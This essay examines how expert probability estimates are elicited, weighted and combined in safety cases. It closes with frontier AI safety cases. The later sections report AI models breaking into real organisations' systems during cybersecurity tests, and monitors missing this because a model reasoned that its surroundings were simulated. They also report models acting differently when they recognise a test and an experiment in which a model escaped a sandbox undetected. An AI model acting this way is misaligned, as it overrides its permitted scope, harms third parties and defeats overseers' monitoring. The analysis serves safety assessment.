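Whether discussion helps depends on the question. Rae and Alexander point out that whoever solves a riddle can convince the others, because the right answer is obvious once stated. Nobody can demonstrate the right failure probability like this, so a group may just move toward the view of the majority or the most confident member. Rae and Alexander still think discussion is worth trying if people share evidence instead of only numbers, hear the minority view and can revise their answers afterwards. The IDEA protocol fits this advice well.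 In SHELF, the pressure to agree could remove a doubter's high estimate of the failure probability from the final answer.

### Scoring the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a different approach in the 1980s, called the classical model. Experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The organiser then weights each expert's answers to the real questions according to their score on the seed questions, which is called performance weighting.

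For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser counts how often the truth actually falls in each. If p is the expected share for an interval, s the observed share and N the number of seed questions, then

T = 2N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

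T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser takes a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and works out what share r of it each interval covers. For one question,

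informativeness = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p/r)

and the organiser averages this over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × informativeness.

Here is a made-up example with ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every background range runs from 0 to 100 and every expert gives the same three numbers each time, with a median of 50.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
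|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 30 to 70 | 45 to 55 | 10 to 90 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| T | 1.50 | 10.62 | 2.11 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.55 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 0.376 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Weight | 89% | 6% | 5% |

Ben, whose narrow ranges miss five answers out of ten, ends up with almost the same weight as Cal, whose ranges contain every answer but are nearly useless. In practice the organiser also excludes everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Ben and leave Ana with 95% of the weight.

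The calibration score measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is miscalibrated, not how large the expert's error is. Ten questions provide little evidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time will still miss two or fewer out of ten about 68% of the time, and so will usually pass.

### Most experts fail, and weighting mainly narrows the answer

Most experts fail even this lenient test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. If all of them had been perfectly calibrated, about one in twenty would have scored that low. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of experts passed in the 33 studies completed between 2006 and early 2015. An expert's reputation can't replace the test. Cooke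 writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations, status or prizes.

Properly checking whether giving the better scorers more weight improves the answers would require the true answers to the real questions, which organisers rarely learn. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead split the seed questions, using 80% of them to set the weights and the rest to test the combined distribution. They repeated this for every possible split, which means 45 times when there are ten seed questions.

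Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration × informativeness) in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. When Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, performance weighting scored higher in 42.

But performance weighting did better because it was more informative, and its calibration was slightly worse. In the 33 studies, it was about twice as informative as equal weighting, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. In the 49 studies, its average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average about 0.5, so both did well. These results therefore give no reason to prefer performance weighting to equal weighting if only calibration matters.

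There were only two test questions, so they could also easily have missed some overconfidence. Ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time will contain both answers 64% of the time, and ranges that contain it 90% of the time will contain both 81% of the time. When a decision depends on the worst plausible case, as the judgement about Sizewell B does, a range that is too narrow is more harmful than one that is too wide.

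Averaging percentiles did much worse than either. Colson and Cooke report that it failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies.

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. One found performance weighting ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and another found no significant difference over 40. Both left out one seed question at a time, and Colson and Cooke use a coin example to show that this is unfair to performance weighting. Two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out to use as the test, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the remaining tosses. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Leaving out any toss shifts weight in the same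 way, towards the expert who thought that result less likely.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

In 2015, the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected to weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. According to Rae and Alexander's summary of the dispute, Bolger and Rowe argued that seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about the subject but chooses sensible ranges could outrank an overconfident specialist, and they saw no reason to think this advantage carries over to the real questions. Cooke replied that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to doubt that calibration carries over.

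Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences in experts' scores are just luck. If they are, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should make no difference. For each seed question, they dealt the panel's answers out at random to imaginary experts, scored those experts, and repeated this 1,000 times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that differences between experts may be luck in about a fifth of the panels.

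So in most panels some experts are better than others, and their skill persists across seed questions, which means the scores aren't just noise. But the test used only seed questions, so it doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe's main point. How far the skill carries over to the real questions presumably depends on how similar they are to the seed questions. An expert who has learned how much repair times vary may not know how wide a range to give for a failure probability of one in 10,000.

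Bolger and Rowe also doubted that ten seed questions are enough. They calculated, according to Williams and colleagues, that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Organisers rarely ask even twenty seed questions. With so few, scores can identify someone like Ben but can't reliably rank two fairly good experts.

### When ten seed questions are worth five

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how misleading the score can be if they aren't. For example, if the questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, and violence rises unexpectedly everywhere, a well-calibrated expert's estimates will be too low for all eight because of one surprise.

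In simulations with fairly strong dependence, calibrated experts should have failed the test 5% of the time, but they failed 10% of the time with ten seed questions and 62% with a hundred of the same kind.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of seed questions with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the ten questions in the example above carried only as much information as five independent ones, every T would halve. Ben's calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15, and his weight from 6% to 34%. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate changes considerably with the assumptions.

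This also affects the finding that most experts fail. In 45 published studies, some of which may overlap with the 49 above, Calleo found that 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. If each set of seed questions had counted as half as many questions, the share would have been 53%. Overconfidence is still widespread after this correction, but the usual figure may overstate it. Correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse, because overly harsh scores still penalise the bad experts most.

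### SHELF against performance weighting

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model. They asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions about how often doctors diagnose it and in which patients. The experts answered first alone, then together using SHELF.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
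|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Performance weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The scores in the last two columns improve when an expert puts a high probability on or near the true answer, so they reflect both calibration and informativeness. SHELF scored best in both columns, and performance weighting had the most accurate medians.

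A study with three experts and ten questions is too small to show which method is better. The SHELF answers were also second attempts, made after the experts had time to think, so some of the improvement might have come without discussion. The researchers also tested performance weighting by leaving out one question at a time, which biases the results against it.

An expert's weight can depend heavily on a few questions. Four of the ten questions asked for a number of people per 100,000, and the other six asked for percentages. One expert gave very different answers from the others on the four per-100,000 questions and received no weight. Without those questions, the same expert would have had the largest weight, 45%. In the meeting, the expert's views on them moved closer to the others', so discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding about scale that had been scored as a lack of expertise.

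### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as elections. They can update their forecasts as news arrives, and the organisers score every forecast, so participants get the regular feedback that safety assessors lack.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the best-known tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, won it. The project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 participants based on their scores, and it also tested training. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained control group. That would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.19 or 0.18, which is a useful gain for an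 hour's work but far too small to correct a tenfold error.

Rae and Alexander list several possible reasons for the superforecasters' success, including intelligence, motivation and more frequent discussion with other forecasters. They add that the superforecasters may have known more about politics. If so, their skill might not extend to judging software.

The project's researchers also found that pushing average forecasts toward 0% or 100% makes them more accurate. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that simple averaging is enough when people have the same information and disagree because of random mistakes, but a more complex method may do better when they have different information.

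Making estimates of failure probability more extreme would be dangerous. Squaring the odds, one way to do this, changes 70% only modestly, to 84%, but it changes a failure probability of one in 100 to about one in 10,000. Assessors of the same system usually read the same documents, so they have little separate information to justify such a change.

Tournament questions rarely concern unlikely events. The study by Tetlock and colleagues comes closest to testing them, using forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers chose kinds of change that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, but even 5% is about one in 500 per year, far more frequent than the failures safety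 engineers worry about. The researchers also warn that the samples were small and that forecasters had little time to think.

They describe a mistake in combining risks over time that also matters for rare failures. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% per year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, but people who average the yearly risks will say 1% and those who add them will say 100%. Likewise, an assessor who accepts a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand should expect a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands. Asking experts for both the probability per demand and the probability over many demands is an easy way to check that they have understood the question.

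### What expertise adds, and what calculation doesn't

Rae and Alexander are sceptical about expert estimates of major accidents in general. They distinguish three advantages an expert could have: private information, an understanding of how things work, and general skill at forecasting. Private information helps little, because nobody has seen enough major accidents. Forecasting skill can only be shown by a track record, and there is none for very rare events. They find it plausible that experts have a better understanding of how things work, but only for local mechanisms that engineers understand well, such as how a loaded beam bends or how a fire spreads through a building.

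By this standard, an engineer who says that a particular sensor fault will make the software ignore a pressure reading deserves more trust than one who says that the software fails once in 10,000 demands. Others can examine the mechanism behind the first claim, but the failure rate also depends on any mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

They also find no evidence that elaborate calculations make expert opinions more accurate. They cite a review of more than thirty papers on shipping accidents that put expert opinions into Bayesian networks, and none of the papers showed that this improved accuracy. The NRC's network for nuclear software does the same kind of calculation. Such a network can keep track of assumptions and show which ones matter, but it can't make the opinions better calibrated.

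Their recommendation of simple averaging is harder to accept in full. Much of the support for it comes from a 1989 review of forecasting research, and the main evidence for performance weighting appeared in the same year as their paper. They also say that only past performance can identify people who are good at forecasting risk, and seed questions are meant to measure that. But the later evidence doesn't contradict them on calibration alone, which is what a safety case needs most.

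### Seed questions for an assurance panel

Almost none of this evidence concerns assurance techniques. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke tested include panels on carp in Lake Erie, obesity, tobacco, ice sheets and volcanic eruptions, and no study name in their list refers to software, testing or code review. Engineers are familiar with the method, since Cooke and colleagues mention its use in nuclear safety, civil aviation and the earthquake resistance of utilities. But even in those fields, seed questions need answers that can be looked up or measured, which largely rules out questions about rare failures.

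Good seed questions are possible for many of the numbers in this field. Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to imagine the experiment that would answer the real question, and then look for similar experiments that somebody has already done. Dong and colleagues did something like this for a panel of eight steel experts. One possible question they give is what fraction of US pig iron was consumed in Indiana in a certain period, which official statistics can answer. Williams and colleagues cite guidance that prefers questions about the future to questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field to questions from a neighbouring one. For assurance, that might mean:

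| Real question | Possible seed question |
|---|---|
| What share of the defects will this review catch? | What share of the planted defects will these reviewers find in another module? |
| How many defects are left? | How many defects will users report in the first year after a different program's release? |
| How much repair work will design inspections save? | How long did the average design defect take to fix during unit testing on a recent project? |
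| Does this system fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000? | On how many of 10,000 simulated demands will this less reliable prototype fail? |

Siemens could already have answered the third question from its records. Comparing those records with the experts' estimates would have been more useful if the experts had also given 90% ranges to score.

The questions should come from different projects, teams and kinds of program, to make them as independent as possible. The last row of the table follows Strigini's suggestion to test experts on easier problems of the same kind. An expert who predicts the prototype well may still know nothing about the more obscure causes that would make a good system fail once in 10,000 demands.

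## Percentages in a safety case for a frontier AI model

AI developers and regulators are considering safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models. Such a case contains many claims that nobody can support with a count, such as claims about what a company's executives would do in an emergency. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried assigning a probability to every part of a small piece of a safety case.

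Their example is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm in question. They expected stronger models to need other arguments, for instance that safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm, or that people can trust it not to. Some models already need other arguments for cyberattacks, since several broke into real organisations' systems during tests reported in 2026. Their arithmetic works the same way for any of these arguments.

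### Seven days to take a model offline

The top claim in the example is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it. The first is that the model gives attackers no useful extra help with known kinds of attack, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues took this outline from a template by Goemans and colleagues and filled in the part about new attacks with invented details.

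Testing can't settle that part, because nobody can test a model's skill at attacks nobody has thought of yet. The template therefore relies on noticing new attacks after release and withdrawing the model. In the worked example, the developer needs at most seven days to do this, and no new attack causes more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The damage limit is based on past attacks, so it also needs an argument that attacks using AI will be no worse.

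The seven days come from three leaf claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

These add up to seven days only if nobody loses time between the steps, which is a further claim. Each leaf claim also needs a supporting claim about its evidence. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if people would behave the same way in a real emergency. That makes seven probabilities: one for each leaf claim given its evidence, one for each supporting claim, and one for the absence of delays.

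Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which a reason to doubt part of a case is called a defeater. A defeater can attack a claim itself, the quality of its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Attackers have sometimes exploited security flaws unnoticed for a long time, which is direct evidence against the claim of detection within a day. Executives who approved the drill might hesitate over a real shutdown that costs the company money, which weakens the step from the drill to the claim. Under the method, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

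Developers have a motive to conclude that their own models are safe, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers look for defeaters. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Assurance 2.0 also compares the probability of a claim before and after seeing the evidence. Suppose an assessor was 95% sure that the company would shut the model down in time, and 96% sure after watching the drill. The drill added one percentage point, and the other 95 came from the assessor's earlier opinion.

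### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

There are two ways to combine the seven probabilities. The product method multiplies them:

confidence = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₇

The sum of doubts subtracts each part's doubt, 1 − P, from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − P₇)]

Barrett and colleagues first tried made-up probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three leaf claims given their evidence. These multiply to 43%, and including the four supporting claims reduced the product to about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the other method gave a lower limit of zero, which allows any probability that the claim is true.

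They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole fragment, with the same confidence in every part. The product method requires the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.27%. The sum of doubts shares a total doubt of 5% among seven parts, which allows each about 0.71% and so requires 99.29%. Lower confidence in the parts falls well short of the target:

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Product | Sum of doubts |
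|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume the parts are independent, but only multiplication does. The chance that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the parts are dependent, so subtracting that sum from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence that every part is true. The upper limit is the confidence in the weakest part. With seven parts at 99.3%, overall confidence is between 95.1% and 99.3%, depending on how strongly the parts tend to be true or false together.

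Shared causes of failure made multiplication too optimistic for two versions of a shutdown program, because the system failed only if both versions did. This safety case fails if any part fails, so shared causes have the opposite effect. If the same team and budget support all three leaf claims, the claims will tend to hold or fail together, and multiplication is too pessimistic. The structure is also stricter than it needs to be, because the company can meet the seven-day deadline even if a leaf claim is false, for example when detection takes two days and the revision takes three.

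Overconfidence in the individual estimates could easily outweigh this caution. If an assessor gives each of seven claims a 99.3% chance, but such claims come true only 90% of the time, the product should be 48% instead of 95%. By the 3/p rule, checking the assessor's 99.3% figure would take over 400 such claims, all of which came true. If a complete safety case had 50 parts, each would need about 99.9% for the product to reach 95%.

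Adding any uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a case that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but the total then depends on another unchecked judgement. They advise using the totals to compare versions of an argument, not as absolute probabilities.

Many practitioners are sceptical of putting numbers on confidence at all. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of the practice and one had a positive view. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates of methods for doing so usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against past cases, and that some of the methods can give implausible results.

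A developer can instead make a weaker claim that is easier to be sure of. Barrett and colleagues contrast claiming that there is no cyber risk with claiming that the probability of harm above a certain size is below a limit. If an assessor is 90% sure that a model poses no risk, the chance of harm could be as high as 10%, according to a worst-case formula that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright derived. If the assessor is instead 97% sure that the chance is at most 1%, the worst case falls to 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.0003, or about 4%.

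### Fifty copies of one language model

For claims about the future, Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel out of language models instead of human experts. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and told each to play one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel works as follows:

1. Each copy reads the question and gives a probability.
2. A program calculates the average and the standard deviation of the 50 answers, and stops if the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points.
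3. Otherwise, every copy receives a summary of the answers and tries again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final answer is a weighted average, in which a copy counts for more if its own answers varied less between rounds.

Copies get more weight for giving steady answers, whether or not those answers are accurate. A copy that answers 80% every time gets more weight than one that moves from 80% to 40% after reading a good argument, even though a Delphi panel is meant to let arguments change people's minds.

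Fifty copies of one model have also learned from the same text. If their errors were as correlated as those of the human experts in Cooke's study, the panel would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent experts. The copies' errors are probably even more correlated, whatever roles they play. Barrett and colleagues set the randomness of the copies' answers high to get more varied opinions, but randomness doesn't give the copies different information.

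To validate the panel, they gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. They compared the panel's answers with the average of Metaculus users' last forecasts. The panel was better calibrated than that average, even though the users sometimes had access to more than six months of extra news.

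This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't make a panel informative, and this one's probabilities were less extreme than the users'.

A hundred questions are also too few to test the level of confidence that the safety case needs. Suppose the panel had been 99.3% confident in every answer. If it was well calibrated, it would make about 0.7 mistakes on average. If it was really right only 98% of the time, it would make about two on average, but would still have a 13% chance of making none.

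The panel differed most from Metaculus users on complicated political and organisational questions in fast-changing situations. Whether executives would take a profitable model offline is a question of this kind. The panel was also wrong more often when its copies disagreed more. Such disagreement could be a useful warning sign, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

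Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Five of the answers were:

| Defeater | Panel's probability |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut models down | 67% ± 6 |
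| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

The other three answers were between 62% and 68%. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs of the whole procedure, so they measure how consistent the panel's answers were, not how accurate. Two of the statements are that something "may" happen, which is true however rarely it happens, so no outcome could show whether 71% or 69% was a good estimate.

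Taken literally, the eight estimates would rule out the safety case. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters, and use the estimates to help decide which to investigate first.

### Weighting different models by seed questions

A panel of different models should have more varied opinions than copies of one model, and seed questions can show which models deserve more weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's performance weighting to such panels. Each model gave a probability for every option in multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, 20% of the questions served as seed questions and the rest as the test.

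A model's score s is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers, and its weight is proportional to e^s. For example, a model that always gives the correct answer 90% gets three times the weight of one that always gives it 30%. The score punishes confident mistakes heavily. Here are the results for seven models of varying ability on the harder test:

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly with over 70% confidence |
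|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Seed-question weights | 87.8% | 1.8% |

Weighting recovered the accuracy that equal averaging had lost to the weaker models, but it did not reduce confident errors any further. Similarly, performance weighting makes the answers of human panels more informative without improving their calibration. With three strong models on the same test, weighting was only two percentage points more accurate than equal averaging. Zheng and Zhang also added artificial bad experts, including one that confidently chose wrong answers, and found that their weighting still worked well.

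The seed questions came from the same exam subjects as the test questions, so skill on the first could easily carry over to the second. Exam questions have known answers, whereas a safety case needs judgements about future decisions and rare accidents. No choice of weights would correct a mistake that all seven models share.

### Forecasters and specialists

Developers could also ask people with a forecasting track record. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) re-examines a widely repeated claim that the best amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That comparison used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than it used for the analysts'. A fairer comparison reduced the advantage to about 10%, which was not statistically significant.

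In a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. This favours teaching experts to forecast over replacing them with forecasters, at least for biological risks that resemble ordinary outbreaks. Forecasting sites can also be badly wrong. Days before the battle of Kyiv in 2022, forecasters put the chance of Russian troops entering the city at only 15%.

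*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) provides a small check on predictions by specialists in AI itself. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release. In May 2026 the institute warned that AI models were likely to become harder to oversee without intervention. By December its tests showed many of the properties relevant to oversight weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The warning was right about the direction, but scoring the researchers' calibration would require dated predictions with probabilities attached.

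### What "unlikely" might mean

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states the main claims of its own risk assessment in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model tends to act in ways its developers did not intend. The report also calls it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown. Four narrower claims support this judgement:

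| Source of evidence | How likely unknown misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes behind these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, all seven parts had to be true. Here, four lines of evidence support the same claim, so together they can justify more confidence than any of them alone. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If each line of evidence is independent and would take someone from even odds to that figure, the combined odds are

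(0.2 / 0.8)² × (0.3 / 0.7)² ≈ 0.011

or a probability of about 1%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four rely on one mistaken assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do in use, the combined probability could stay near 20%.

The size of the remaining risk also depends on how the words are read. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of misalignment without effective mitigation is 2%. If they mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.25%, one-eighth as high. Both readings are reasonable, but a regulator might accept the lower risk and reject the higher one.

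### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. A safety case for the testing would have needed a leaf claim that the test environment was isolated, and that claim was false for the runs in which the incidents occurred.

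In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Barrett and colleagues' example allowed one day to detect a new type of attack, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion in its own test records. Their example concerns monitoring for attacks in the outside world, which is a different task, but the delay is still a reason to doubt 99.3% confidence in detection within a day.

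Other developers have had similar trouble. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, and that fast development and expensive computing are putting pressure on testers.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also compared two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, before choosing which to release. The chosen version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic now believes that a change to that version's training probably contributed to its unusual misalignment. The tests were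 too imprecise to show how much the choice of version mattered.

After the incidents, Anthropic recreated a similar situation in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These percentages come from counting runs in which an automated tester was actively trying to provoke this behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary work, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often the models behave this way in normal use.

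Incident rates can vary greatly with the circumstances of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% range 10% to 36%). The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is about 5,000 times the second, but the models, tasks and network connections also differed. An assessor would have no good reason to choose either as the rate for ordinary use.

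Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors built to stop this kind of escape caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran that check, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one.

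### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that the situation isn't real. Test results can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

In Anthropic's simulations, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so some of this behaviour might never occur in real use. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly given the same reason while attacking real systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the AISI incident and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning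 mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for a later model, Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and this had affected a choice it made. The figures for three other recent models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

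Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no dangerous behaviour. By the 3/p rule, the rate of such behaviour is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. If 430 of the transcripts are affected and they are a random sample, discarding them raises that limit only to about 0.5%. But models may recognise a test most easily when a scenario contains an obvious temptation to misbehave, and those scenarios are the reason for the audit. If all the transcripts of such scenarios are among the 430, the other 570 contain no information about how the model responds to temptation.

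AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) raises a related problem for claims about monitoring. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored and can do more without writing down their reasoning. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore miss more of what the model is doing.

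AISI also instructed models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A safety case can use the 16% figure only if the model would refuse as often in real use, and it may have refused here because it recognised the test.

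For models that AISI had tested earlier, fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded unnoticed. A developer who had used that figure in the safety case for Mythos 5.2 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of at least three.

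## How a safety case should use an elicited percentage

The 15% figure went out of date, but it came from a count. Much of a safety case for an AI model will rest on expert opinion instead. Researchers have defended four ways of handling the numbers experts give: combining them into one number for the whole argument, using them only to rank doubts, replacing them with worst-case bounds, or leaving them out.

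Suppose that 10% of attempts to misuse a model succeed. The developer adds a safeguard, and an expert is 95% confident that it cuts the success rate to 0.1% or less. If the developer simply repeats the 0.1% figure in the safety case, they are claiming a hundredfold gain.

### Combining the numbers

The expert has said nothing about the other 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that includes it:

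overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is the confidence that the argument is right. If the safeguard has no effect whenever the expert is wrong, the expected success rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

which is a 17-fold gain. About five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the 5% doubt. Even if the safeguard stopped every attempt whenever the expert was right, the total would only fall to 0.5%, but halving the doubt would bring it down to 0.35%.

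The 95% may itself be too high. Suppose that this expert's earlier 95% claims have held only 80% of the time. The expected success rate is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

and the gain is about fivefold. The hundredfold claim overstates it by a factor of 20.

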